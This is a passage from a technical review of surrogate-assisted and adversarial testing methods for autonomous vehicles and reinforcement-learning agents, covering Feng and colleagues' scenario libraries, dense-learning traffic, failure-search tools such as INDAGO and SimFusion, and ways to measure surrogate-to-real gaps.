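Feng and colleagues wanted a library that a testing agency could build once and use on cars from any manufacturer. The method could instead use a separate surrogate for each car. Earlier methods came close to this by testing a particular car repeatedly and adjusting the sampling to fit it. Feng and colleagues object that those methods need far too many tests once scenarios have many parameters, and that they produce scenarios suited only to that car.

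This requires the cars to be well developed, so that failures are rare, and to share the "generic features" mentioned earlier, just as human drivers have individual habits but a lot in common. To justify calibrating their surrogates on human driving, the researchers argue that many automated cars learn by imitating people, that situations that are hard for people are worth testing anyway, and that a car that drives like a human is safer among human drivers.

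These are decent reasons for starting with a human-like surrogate, but they don't show that automated cars fail where humans do. The surrogates in these studies are formulas that receive the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle. They can't misread a camera image or lose track of a motorcycle, so testing with them can't reveal where a real car would make such mistakes. It is also less plausible that drivers share failures than that they share ordinary driving behaviour. Two cars may both keep a two-second gap on a clear road, but only one may brake too late in an unusual situation.

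Feng and colleagues note in Part II that a manufacturer is in a better position than an agency because it can build the library with a model of its own car.

### Three driving tasks

Part II applies the method to the three tasks whose random-testing counts appeared earlier.

| Task | Parameters | Surrogate agent | Random tests | Tests with the library | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
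| Cut-in | 2 | Car-following formula | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 times |
| Highway exit | 4 | Lane-changing formula with route planning | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 times |
| Car-following | 33 | Car-following formula | 18,750,000 | 50 | 375,000 times |

For cut-ins, the surrogate was the *intelligent driver model* (IDM), the car-following formula described earlier. Feng and colleagues capped its braking at 4 m/s² so that it would sometimes crash. The library had 184 cut-ins, about 5% of the total. The car under test combined adaptive cruise control with automatic emergency braking. Both testing methods gave about the same accident rate.

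That agreement matters more than the figure of 51. At ε = 0.05, only two or three of those 51 tests would have come from the 3,236 cut-ins outside the library, and that few could easily miss a whole region of failures. The 96,300 random tests make a large missed region unlikely in this case, but a tester who relied on the library alone wouldn't have them.

In the highway-exit task, a car travelling at 30 m/s has 200 metres to move into the right-hand lane and exit. The four parameters are the starting positions and speeds of two other cars in that lane, which gives 1.64 million scenarios. Failure means missing the exit, so an overcautious car can fail without being in danger. To guide the search, Feng and colleagues measured the car's opportunity to change lanes. They plotted every time and place at which a lane change would be safe and calculated the area of that region. A smaller area meant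 a harder scenario. The surrogate chose gaps using MOBIL, a formula for human lane changes that weighs the driver's gain against the braking the lane change forces on others. The library contained 1,895 scenarios, or 0.12% of the total.

#### Thirty-three parameters

The car-following task has too many scenarios to list, so Feng and colleagues broke each one into a chain of decisions. Every second the leading car picks an acceleration u, and the situation s at that moment consists of its speed, the gap between the cars and how fast the gap is closing. For each combination they computed

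$$Q(s, u) = P(S \mid s, u)\,p(u \mid s)$$

which is criticality for a single decision. It multiplies the chance that the surrogate ends up crashing by the chance that a human driver in the leading car would choose u. Adding up Q over all the accelerations gives the chance of a crash starting from s. That sum supplies the crash probability for whichever decision led to s, so a computer can work backwards from the collisions. There are 45,885 situations and 31 accelerations, or 1.4 million combinations, compared with about 10⁴⁹ complete scenarios. The calculation took 20 minutes on a single workstation.

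The library in this task is a rule for how the leading car should drive. Apart from occasional exploration, the car chooses each acceleration with probability proportional to Q. Suppose the leader is travelling at 38 m/s, 6 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 2 m/s. It is most likely to brake at 3.4 m/s². Braking at the maximum of 4 m/s² would be more dangerous, but human drivers do it so rarely that its criticality is lower.

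The shortcut requires the leading driver's next move to depend only on the current situation. The model simplifies this further by making the move depend only on the leader's speed, so it leaves out real drivers' reactions to the traffic ahead of them.

#### Comparing the reductions

Feng and colleagues attribute the wide range of reductions, from 255 to 375,000 times, mainly to how closely each surrogate resembled the car under test. That fits the highway exit task, which needed about 50 times as many library tests as either of the other tasks, but it doesn't explain the difference between cut-ins and car-following. Those two tasks used the same surrogate formula and the same car under test, and each needed about 50 library tests. The reduction was 200 times larger for car-following because random testing needed far more tests there, since accidents were rarer and the researchers wanted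 a tighter estimate.

The test counts also give a rough idea of how good each library was. When the surrogate either always crashes or never crashes in a given scenario, all failures inside the library have the same weight. Ignoring exploration, the formula for random testing then applies again, with the library's precision π in place of the failure rate:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z}{b}\right)^2\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

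Here π is the share of library tests in which the real car fails. The paper doesn't report π, but at 95% confidence its published counts imply about 46% for cut-ins, 66% for car-following and 4% for the highway exit. The exit figure may be too low, since a few heavily weighted failures outside the library could also have raised the number of tests. Either way, the lane-changing surrogate was a much poorer match for its car.

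Part II proposes updating the surrogate as results come in from the car under test, and Feng and colleagues then did this in their 2020 paper.

### From single scenarios to continuous traffic

A cut-in lasts a few seconds and involves two cars. On a real highway, dozens of cars make decisions every second for as long as the trip lasts, and importance sampling copes badly with that. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all the decisions in it:

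$$\frac{p(x)}{r(x)} = \prod_{k}\frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{r(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here u_k is the set of moves the surrounding cars make at step k, and s_k is the traffic situation at that step. The effects of small changes to the probabilities multiply over a drive. If changing the probabilities of one decision raised the average squared weight by 1%, changing a thousand independent decisions the same way would multiply it by about 21,000, and a few drives with huge weights would dominate the estimate.

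In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by changing very few decisions. A decision left at its natural probability contributes a factor of exactly 1. Most crashes result from a few moves by one or two vehicles, so nearly all the surrounding traffic can behave normally nearly all the time. The researchers cite figures showing that crashes involving no more than two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal injuries in US motor-vehicle crashes in 2018.

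The method starts with a simulation of normal traffic. Recordings of drivers in Michigan were used to work out how often people accelerate, brake or change lanes in a given situation, and each simulated car picks one of 33 moves every second at those rates. To make the traffic adversarial, the program estimates at each step how likely each possible move by each car near the one under test is to cause a crash, then multiplies this by how often human drivers make that move. If a nearby car is critical by this measure, the program raises the probability of its dangerous moves. The other cars keep choosing moves at the normal rates.

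To estimate the chance of a crash, the program uses the surrogate to predict how the car under test will respond. In the cut-in study, the surrogate drove through complete scenarios before testing started. Here it repeatedly predicts the car's next few moves during the real test. If its predictions are wrong, the program picks the wrong vehicle or the wrong moment, and the tester needs more drives to reach the same precision.

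The surrogate combined IDM for speed with a randomised version of MOBIL for lane changes. Feng and colleagues used it to test two simulated cars. The first used the same two formulas with different settings, such as a gap of 1.2 seconds where the surrogate kept 1.5, so the surrogate was close to a copy of the car it was testing. The second car provides better evidence because it had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a reward for going fast. The researchers report that the new environment cut the required testing by "multiple orders of magnitude" compared with natural traffic.

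### Learning when to attack

The 2021 environment used hand-written rules to set how much to raise the probability of a dangerous move. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced those rules with a trained neural network. A criticality measure, which is a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within about the next second, still determines the vehicle and the move. The network takes in the positions and speeds of the nearby cars and sets the probability of the move between 0.1% and 99.9%.

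The shortage of failures also makes such a network hard to train, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and adds only noise. *Dense* learning skips these moments and links each critical one directly to the next. In a preliminary experiment, where the network was trained to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7%, while one trained on the full data made no progress.

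The network has to reduce the variance of the crash rate estimate, so the researchers derived its reward from the variance formula. The reward is zero for a drive without a crash. For a drive with a crash, it is a penalty equal to the product of two importance weights, one for the network being trained and one for the procedure that generates the training drives. The penalty is large when the network makes a kind of crash too rare relative to its natural frequency, so training pushes it to produce that kind more often.

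This reward has a loophole. A network that generates its own training drives can also avoid penalties by never producing the crashes that are hard to estimate. In the experiment, a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues prevented this by generating all the training drives with a fixed procedure that made the dangerous move 1% of the time, whatever the network had learned.

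#### Results in simulation and on test tracks

The table shows how many drives it took to reach a relative half-width of 0.3.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
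| Roundabout in Germany (simulated) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre highway, the car crashed about once in 6 million drives in natural traffic and once in 311 drives in trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, but the comparison was too imprecise to detect a bias of 10% or 20%. Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million natural drives, which at the natural crash rate contain only about 37 crashes, so that rate is uncertain by about a third.

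The researchers also tested a different simulated car in the same traffic, without retraining anything, and again found a reduction of about 1,000 times. This is some of the more direct evidence for the shared-behaviour assumption, although two simulated cars are a small sample of what manufacturers might build.

The trained traffic can still miss some kinds of crash. If a crash develops entirely from moments rated harmless by the criticality measure, the traffic produces it only at its natural rate, with a weight of 1. The average crash on the 400-metre highway had a weight of about 1/20,000, so one crash of the missed kind would dominate the estimate. A tester who never saw one would report a crash rate that was too low.

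The track tests used a real Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on an otherwise empty track. Simulated cars surrounded it, and the Lincoln received their positions by radio. This tests how the car plans and steers, but not whether it can recognise other vehicles with its own sensors.

The very large reductions on the tracks aren't comparable with those in simulation. Even with the reduction achieved in simulation, a track test would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the researchers switched to a simpler model of natural traffic based on randomised versions of IDM and MOBIL. In 2021 the same group had found that standard formulas like these produce unnatural distributions of speeds and gaps. The track results show that the equipment works with a physical car, but they are poor evidence of how often that car would crash on a road,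 and nobody could drive the 25 million laps needed to check them.

### Adversarial testing since 2025

More recent systems also adjust the traffic to the car under test. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that surrounds a car with virtual and physical vehicles and makes them more aggressive when the car is coping well. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) presents a method that lets the tester set the level of aggression, with simulated tests at an intersection without traffic lights, in highway lane changes and at a merging ramp. Both systems are designed to find the limits of a car's ability. To estimate a crash rate for real roads from such tests, a tester would also need to know how likely each aggressive move was in the test and on those roads.

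Yang and colleagues cite an adaptive version of the dense-learning environment. They use learned predictors to extend the approach to games and walking robots, where no standard formula describes how a competent agent behaves.

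## Searching a surrogate for failures

A tester who only wants to find failures can ignore how often scenarios occur naturally and search for those with the highest failure scores. The tester can't estimate a failure rate from the results, because a search doesn't draw scenarios with known probabilities.

### Three ways to search

Each method below needs a failure predictor and a rule for which scenarios are valid. Each search returns one scenario to run on the real agent, and the tester repeats the search to get more.

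Uesato and colleagues searched for failures by *ranking a random pool*, running the agent in the top-scoring scenario of each random batch. This method can only return scenarios that are already in the pool, so if one valid scenario in a million makes the agent fail, a pool of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. The method also slows down when most random scenarios break the rules and the tester has to throw them away.

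Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, used a form of ranking to test a drone's obstacle avoidance. Each scenario places two box-shaped obstacles near the flight path, with the layout described by ten numbers. A neural network trained on simulated flights along one reference route predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle, and the researchers rotate and shift other routes to match the reference. Their program scores repeated batches of random layouts and keeps a short list of those with the closest predicted passes. It then swaps in layouts that make the list more varied, provided the network predicts a gap under 1.5 metres. In full simulation, 42% of the selected layouts brought the drone that close, compared with about 10% of random ones. The other 58% were false alarms, partly because the network was less reliable on routes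 unlike the reference.

A *genetic algorithm* improves a whole population of scenarios at once. In each round, it copies the best few unchanged and fills the other places with offspring. To make each one, it picks two high-scoring parents, usually swaps some of their parameters (*crossover*) and then changes a parameter or two (*mutation*). In a parking task, crossover might combine the target space of one scenario with the starting position of another. When time runs out, the algorithm returns the scenario with the highest score. Its usual weakness is that the population fills up with near-copies of one good scenario, and repeated searches may end in the same place.

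*Hill climbing* improves a single scenario. The program creates several slightly changed versions, moves to the one with the highest score, and repeats until time runs out. It stays put if no version scores higher, so it can get stuck on a small peak. With a neural network as the predictor, the program can also calculate the *gradient*, which consists of the slopes

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

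for each parameter x_j. A steep slope means that a small change in that parameter has a large effect on the score, and its sign gives the direction in which the score rises. The program then changes the most influential parameter in that direction instead of picking one at random. The slope only holds close to the current scenario, though, so a large step can overshoot. For a parameter such as the number of a parking space, a slope has no clear meaning, because space 8 isn't "slightly more" than space 7.

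### INDAGO

Biagiola and Tonella compared all three methods in their work on INDAGO, a tool that uses either hill climbing or a genetic algorithm to find scenarios that its classifier scores highly. Both algorithms can start from random scenarios or from seeds, which are scenarios the agent failed during training. The agent may have since learned to handle a seed, but a small change to it might make the agent fail again. Both algorithms can also use the classifier's gradient to decide what to mutate.

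The three test environments have quite different kinds of scenario:

- In the parking task, a scenario sets the target space, the spaces that other cars occupy, and the agent's starting position and heading. There are 20 spaces, and the target has to be empty. The agent fails if it hits a parked car or runs out of time.
- In the humanoid task, 47 numbers set the robot's starting posture and the speed of its joints. Each can differ by at most 0.03 from its standard value. The agent fails if the robot falls within 300 time steps.
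- In the driving task, 12 commands, such as "left curve" with a length, define a track. It may not cross itself, and it needs at least three curves, one of them of 120 degrees or more. The agent steers by camera and fails if it leaves the road.

The logs contained about 7,000 to 11,000 runs. Each method produced 100 scenarios, with 5 seconds to search for each one, or 30 seconds for driving. Biagiola and Tonella then ran the agent in every scenario. In the humanoid and driving simulators, where results vary between runs, they ran each scenario ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed more than half the time. The table gives the average number of failures over ten repetitions of the experiment. All four INDAGO rows use the gradient. The last row comes from a separate comparison in which they reran failures from the log.

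| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking a random pool | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random scenarios | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from logged failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from random scenarios | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm from logged failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying logged failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

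The seeds account for much of INDAGO's success. When the searches started from random scenarios, neither algorithm beat simple ranking in parking or driving. Hill climbing beat ranking on the humanoid, where all 47 parameters are continuous and a random pool covers the possibilities thinly, but the numbers are very small. In parking, replaying old failures found more than any search did. *DreamTest* reports more failures than INDAGO on average on all three tasks. It counts only new failures, because a search that starts from an old one may return something very close to it.

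#### Are the failures different?

Biagiola and Tonella grouped similar failures into clusters and measured diversity in two ways. *Coverage* is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. *Entropy* measures how evenly its failures are spread over the k clusters:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \log_2 \eta_i$$

Here η_i is the share of the method's failures that fall in cluster i. With two clusters, an even split gives an entropy of 1, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47, and having every failure in one cluster gives 0. The researchers applied both measures to the scenarios and, separately, to the agent's path during each failure.

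The genetic algorithm found more failures, but many of them were similar by these measures. Its 27 parking failures had a scenario entropy of only 0.02, compared with 0.93 for the 13 that hill climbing found. In driving, its 42 failures came from very different tracks (0.98), but the car left the road in much the same way on most of them (0.13). Biagiola and Tonella therefore recommend hill climbing with seeds and the gradient. On average it found about 50% more failures than ranking, and its failures were 78% more diverse in their scenarios and 74% more diverse in the agent's behaviour. They also recommend replaying old failures, because replay and search tended to find different ones.

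For the agents trained on easier versions of the tasks, replay found only one or two failures per task. Hill climbing from random scenarios found three per task with a classifier. With a regression on severity, it found three in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving. The regression may not have helped in parking because a run there can be long simply because the target space is far away.

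A search for difficult scenarios can also find impossible ones, which reveal nothing about the agent. To check for this, Biagiola and Tonella trained the original agents further on the scenarios the searches had found. The agents learned to handle them, so the failures came from weaknesses that developers could fix.

### Making diversity a goal

INDAGO searches only for high failure scores, so the variety in the failures it finds is a by-product. Bartlett and colleagues made variety a second objective in INDAGO-NEXUS. Their genetic algorithm gives each scenario the usual failure score and measures how different it is from the scenarios already chosen for testing. Unless the surrogate also predicts which states the agent will pass through, the algorithm compares the scenarios' parameters, because the agent's behaviour is unknown before the run.

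The two objectives often conflict. The algorithm keeps the scenarios that no other scenario beats on both, a set known as the *Pareto front*. Suppose scenario A has a score of 0.9 and a distance of 1 from the earlier choices, B has 0.7 and 4, and C has 0.6 and 3. B beats C on both, so only A and B are on the front. When the front stops improving, the algorithm picks one scenario from it, adds that scenario to the list for testing and starts again. It can pick the one with the highest score or the *knee point*, where a small gain on one objective would mean a large loss on the other.

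Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO-NEXUS and INDAGO's genetic algorithm 50 times on each of the three tasks, and clustered the agent's paths to count the kinds of failure each tool found. In parking, the median was 7 kinds for INDAGO-NEXUS and 5 for INDAGO, although INDAGO found more failures in total (14.5 against 10). In driving, the medians were 5.5 for INDAGO-NEXUS and 3 for INDAGO, but INDAGO-NEXUS's results varied widely, with an interquartile range of 6. Both tools found one kind of failure in the humanoid task, so INDAGO-NEXUS's second objective didn't help where failures were hardest to find.

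INDAGO-NEXUS also took 18% to 67% less time to find its first failure, perhaps partly because the two programs use different rules for when to stop searching. INDAGO's times in the parking task had a median of 150.53 and an interquartile range of only 0.03, which suggests that a fixed time limit determined them. INDAGO-NEXUS instead moves on as soon as progress stalls.

### Why high scores attract errors

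A predictor's score is partly real danger and partly error. A search that picks the highest score out of many therefore tends to find scenarios that are dangerous, but also ones whose danger the predictor overestimates. This happens even if the predictor's errors average zero over all scenarios.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let the score be s = t + e, where t is the true danger and e is the error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_t² and σ_e². Among scenarios with score s, the average error is

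$$E[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,s$$

If the variances are equal, on average half of a high score is error. The table gives the expected values for the top-scoring scenario in pools of different sizes, measured in standard deviations of the true danger.

| Size of pool | Top score | True danger | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
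| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A bigger search still finds more dangerous scenarios in this model, but the overestimate grows just as fast. This is worse if a few errors are very large, because a thorough search will find those first. Genetic algorithms and hill climbing can also move away from the training data into regions where nothing has corrected the predictor's mistakes.

The INDAGO results for the humanoid may be an example. The classifier's precision was 62% on held-out data from the log, but at most 4% of the scenarios that the searches chose for their high scores were failures. Selection can't explain the whole drop, because the log records a weaker agent that was also taking random actions to learn. The other tasks don't show a drop. In parking, precision was 24% on the log, and 27% of the scenarios that the genetic algorithm chose were failures. In driving, the figures were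 25% and 42%.

Bartlett and colleagues' results are mixed too. In parking, picking the highest-scoring scenario from the Pareto front led to 7 real failures, compared with 10 for the knee point. In one driving configuration, it led to 50, compared with 30 for the knee point.

Biagiola and Tonella accept that their classifier is only an approximation, but argue that a search doesn't need exact predictions as long as higher scores tend to lead towards real failures. That is reasonable if the tester runs the real agent in every scenario the search returns, as they did. Otherwise, the tester doesn't know how many of the predicted failures are false alarms.

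### Running the real system during the search

INDAGO runs the real agent only after the search and doesn't use the results to improve its predictor. Other methods use real runs during the search. ARIsTEO, as Shrinah and colleagues describe it, searches a surrogate for a failure and then checks that failure on the original system. If the original system doesn't fail, the tool refines the surrogate and searches again.

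In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023), Jodat, Chandar and colleagues use a rule to decide which tests need a real run. For each test x, their surrogate predicts a number F̂(x), where a positive value means the system passes and a negative value means it fails. They measure the surrogate's average error e on held-out tests and accept the prediction only if the whole interval from F̂(x) − e to F̂(x) + e lies on one side of zero. With an average error of 2, a prediction of 8 gives an interval from 6 to 10, so the program records a pass without running the system. A prediction of −1 gives an interval from −3 to 1, so the program runs the system, adds the true result to the training data and retrains the surrogate. The full version trains seven types of model each time and uses the one with the lowest error.

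The researchers applied this to random tests of simulated flight-control components, an aircraft autopilot and a system that manages network traffic. They wanted simple rules that describe when a system fails, so that engineers could recognise failures caused by unreasonable tests. One rule was that the autopilot can't climb to its target altitude if the pilot holds the nose down and gives almost no throttle.

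On 12 test problems quick enough to check in full, the program mislabelled 1.43% of its tests on average, compared with 1.99% for the best single type of model. Across all 16 problems, the resulting rules classified 83% of new random tests correctly, with a precision of 72% and a recall of 88%. Rules learned from random testing alone had a precision of 57% and a recall of 83%.

Many individual errors are larger than the interval allows for, because e is only an average. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 42% exceed e, and a prediction that only just qualifies as a pass would be wrong about one time in five. The error may also be larger among failures than among the many easy passes, and a wrong prediction far from zero never triggers the run that would correct it. Jodat and colleagues drew their tests at random, which makes them less likely to encounter these errors than a search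 would be, and none of their systems was a learned agent.

#### Comparison with a cheap simulator

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested the interval rule inside a genetic search and compared it with their own method, which uses two simulators of the same driving program. One simulator leaves out details such as realistic sensors and is about two to four times faster. SimFusion uses a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree on the outcome, rather than whether the car will fail, and runs the scenario in the faster simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8. The researchers trained the classifier on 592 scenarios that they had run in both simulators, and trained the surrogate for the interval rule on the results from the slower one.

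They tested two driving programs on three tasks: braking for a pedestrian, reacting to a cut-in, and changing lanes on a highway. Within each task, every method had the same search time, which ranged from 2.5 to 6 hours across tasks. The table shows the average number of failures over six runs, counting only those the compute-intensive simulator confirmed. The percentage in brackets is the share of failure clusters the method reached.

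| Method | Braking | Cut-in | Highway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap simulator only | 17 (23%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (22%) |
| Costly simulator only | 76 (60%) | 129 (83%) | 16 (77%) |
| Surrogate with interval rule | 164 (11%) | 88 (17%) | 37 (55%) |
| SimFusion | 247 (94%) | 177 (100%) | 44 (88%) |

In the braking task, searching with the surrogate found more than twice as many failures as searching with the slow simulator alone, but far fewer kinds. In the cut-in task, the surrogate search considered more than twice as many scenarios but found fewer failures. SimFusion found the most failures and the most kinds on every task. It was also faster than the surrogate, even counting the time spent on training data. In the tests of the first driving program, it took an average of 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 for the surrogate.

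These results support using two simulators more strongly than they support predicting when the simulators will agree. When Sorokin and colleagues replaced the classifier with a random choice of simulator, SimFusion outperformed that version by only 17% for one driving program and 22% for the other. Going by those margins, random switching would have found more failures than the surrogate on the braking and cut-in tasks, and about as many on the highway. The classifier's precision in the braking task was 79%, barely above the 78.5% of that driving program's scenarios on which the simulators agreed anyway. The comparison also comes from SimFusion's developers, who built their own version of the interval method.

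The fast simulator also missed real failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed there and ran them in the slower simulator. The car failed in 20% of the sampled braking scenarios and 16% of the sampled highway scenarios. The interval rule can also miss failures, because when the surrogate confidently predicts a pass, the program accepts it without running the scenario. Checking the failures a search reports doesn't reveal these cases, so the tester also has to run some of the scenarios that the surrogate or the fast simulator rates as safe.

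## Measuring the surrogate-to-real gap

Every surrogate misjudges some scenarios, and a tester needs to know how badly it misjudges them for the agent under test. Yang and colleagues define the gap for each scenario s as

$$g(s) = f^*(s) - f(s)$$

Here f*(s) is the probability that the agent under test fails, and f(s) is the surrogate's estimate of it. A positive gap means that the scenario is more dangerous than the surrogate predicts, and a negative gap means that it is less dangerous. Feng and colleagues (2020) used the same difference, with a simulated driver supplying the estimate. The gap causes a library to leave out some critical scenarios, which they called *underweight*, and to include some harmless ones, which they called *overweight*.

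### Two sources of error

When the estimate comes from a predictor trained on a surrogate agent, the gap has two parts. If f_S(s) is the surrogate agent's true failure probability, then

$$g(s) = \underbrace{f^*(s) - f_S(s)}_{\text{agent mismatch}} + \underbrace{f_S(s) - f(s)}_{\text{prediction error}}$$

Feng and colleagues ran the simulated driver in each scenario instead of predicting what it would do, so their results had no prediction error. Yang and colleagues' results had both prediction error and a surrogate-to-real gap.

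The mismatch between the two agents and the predictor's error can offset each other. Suppose the real agent fails a scenario 30% of the time, the surrogate agent fails it 10% of the time, and the predictor gives 25%. The gap between the real failure rate and the prediction is only 5 percentage points, but it combines a mismatch of +20 (30 − 10) with a prediction error of −15 (10 − 25). More training data from the surrogate agent would pull the prediction towards 10% and widen the gap.

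A tester can measure the prediction error without the agent under test by running the surrogate agent in scenarios that the predictor has never seen. Part of this error may come from class balancing, which distorts the scores. To measure the agent mismatch, the tester has to run both agents in the same scenarios.

*DreamTest* compares a finished agent with its earlier versions. The finished agent is rerun in the same scenarios, and the new outcomes are compared with those recorded during training. The percentages in brackets are calculated from the study's rounded failure rates.

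| Task | Scenarios rerun | Labels that changed | Recorded failures that passed | Recorded passes that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 (about 60%) | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 (about 59%) | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 (about 38%) | 291 |

Overall agreement is high, at 98% in parking, but only because nearly all the scenarios are easy. Most of the failures in the parking record are no longer failures.

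Some of these changes are not agent mismatch, because an agent with some randomness can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. If it fails a scenario half the time, two runs will differ half the time. In parking, the changes went mostly from failure to pass, as they would if the agent had improved. In the humanoid task, they went both ways in almost equal numbers, so chance may account for many of them. To separate the two effects, the tester would have to run the finished agent twice in each scenario and count how often the results differ.

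### What a single test reveals

A test returns 1 or 0, but f*(s) is a probability. Feng and colleagues treat each test as one observation of the gap. This works for their simulated car because it always responds to a given cut-in the same way, so f*(s) is either 0 or 1 and one run shows which.

Comparing the surrogate's prediction with a single run doesn't work for an agent whose results vary. Suppose the surrogate gives a scenario a failure probability of 0.3. The observed difference will be +0.7 if the agent fails and −0.3 if it passes, even if the surrogate is exactly right. To measure a failure probability of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the tester would need 138 runs of that scenario. Doing this for all 3,420 cut-ins would take about 470,000 runs, more than twice as many as random testing needed to estimate the car's overall failure rate. If the parameters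 are continuous, as they are for the walking robot, the number of scenarios is unlimited.

The tester can still measure the average gap over a group of scenarios. If the agent fails in 120 of 1,000 scenarios that the surrogate scored at about 0.3, the average gap in that group is about −0.18. But positive and negative gaps cancel, so if half the scenarios in a group have a gap of +0.2 and half have a gap of −0.2, the average is zero, the same as if the surrogate had predicted every scenario perfectly.

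Squaring the differences prevents the cancelling but adds noise. If y is the result of a run, then

$$E\left[(y - f)^2\right] = g^2 + f^*(1 - f^*)$$

The last term is the agent's own randomness, which a perfect surrogate can't remove. One way around this is to run each scenario twice and multiply the two differences. If the runs are independent, the noise averages out:

$$E\left[(y_1 - f)(y_2 - f)\right] = g^2$$

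The mean of these products over many scenarios estimates the mean squared gap and requires two runs per scenario. This method can take many runs to detect failures that the surrogate misses. If the surrogate predicts no chance of failure in a scenario where the agent fails 10% of the time, only one pair of runs in a hundred would reveal any gap.

### Ranking scenarios for the real agent

Yang and colleagues define g but don't report it. They report average precision (AP), precision and recall, which measure how well the predictor picks out the real agent's failures. For each task, they trained one predictor on the agent under test and two on other agents, and scored all three against results from the agent under test.

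| Task | AP, trained on another agent | AP, trained on a further agent | AP, trained on the agent under test | Failure rate of the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit game | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.151 | at most 3.3% |
| Landmark game | 0.119 | 0.306 | 0.668 | at most 7.9% |
| Walker | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.214 | at most 10.3% |

The last column is calculated from other figures in the paper. The share of scenarios that a predictor flags equals the failure rate times recall, divided by precision. Because that share can't exceed 100%, the failure rate can't exceed precision divided by recall. The limits come from the predictors that flagged the most scenarios. Given these limits, every predictor in the table ranked failures better than chance, although the weaker walker predictor may have been only slightly better.

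Comparing predictors on the same task helps separate the two sources of error. A predictor trained on the agent under test has no agent mismatch, so any shortfall from an AP of 1 must have another cause. In the pursuit game, AP is low even for this predictor, and training on a different version of the agent roughly halves it. In the landmark game, predictors trained on the two other versions reach only 18% and 46% of the AP of one trained on the agent under test. Agent mismatch is therefore the main problem in the landmark game, while in the pursuit game better prediction would matter at least as much. The choice of surrogate agent also makes a large difference. Training on one walker agent gave 85% of the AP achieved by training on the agent under test, and training on the other gave 57%.

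The predictor trained on the agent under test is a reference point, but other predictors can score higher. After further training on test results, one of the other walker predictors reached an AP of 0.267, compared with 0.214 for the reference. An AP of 1 may also be impossible. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time in one tenth of all scenarios and never fails in the rest. A surrogate with no gap would rank that tenth highest, but only one in five of those runs would end in failure, so its AP would be about 0.2.

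Precision and recall describe what happens at one cut-off. At a score of 0.5, the predictors in the first column of AP figures did as follows:

| Task | Precision | Recall | Tests per failure found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit game | 5.8% | 56% | 17 |
| Landmark game | 13.7% | 37% | 7 |
| Walker | 17.2% | 41% | 6 |

These figures can move in the opposite direction to AP. In one pursuit-game experiment, where the predictor learned from tests it had selected, the ranking improved, with AP rising from 0.081 to 0.127. Precision at the 0.5 cut-off rose from 6% to 35%, but recall fell from 56% to 10%, so a tester who kept that cut-off would have missed nine in ten failures.

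### The cost in extra tests

For a tester estimating a failure rate, the most relevant measure of the gap is how many extra tests it requires. An invented example shows how large that number can be.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios, and the agent always fails in 10 of them and never in the rest, so its failure rate is 0.01. The tester has a library of 10 scenarios that contains only 8 of the failures. The two missing failures are underweight, and the two library scenarios that the agent passes are overweight. Following the sampling rule of Feng and colleagues, the tester draws 90% of tests from the library and 10% from outside it (ε = 0.1). The table gives the number of tests needed for a relative half-width of 0.2 at 95% confidence, for this library and some others.

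| Method | Failures in the library | Harmless scenarios in the library | Tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect library | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Two harmless scenarios added | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Ninety harmless scenarios added | 10 | 90 | 970 |
| Two failures replaced by harmless scenarios | 8 | 2 | 19,000 |
| Random testing | – | – | 9,500 |

The library with two missing failures needs twice as many tests as random testing. Almost all of this is due to the missing failures, not the harmless scenarios in their place. A library in which nine out of ten scenarios are harmless still needs only a tenth as many tests as random testing if it contains every failure.

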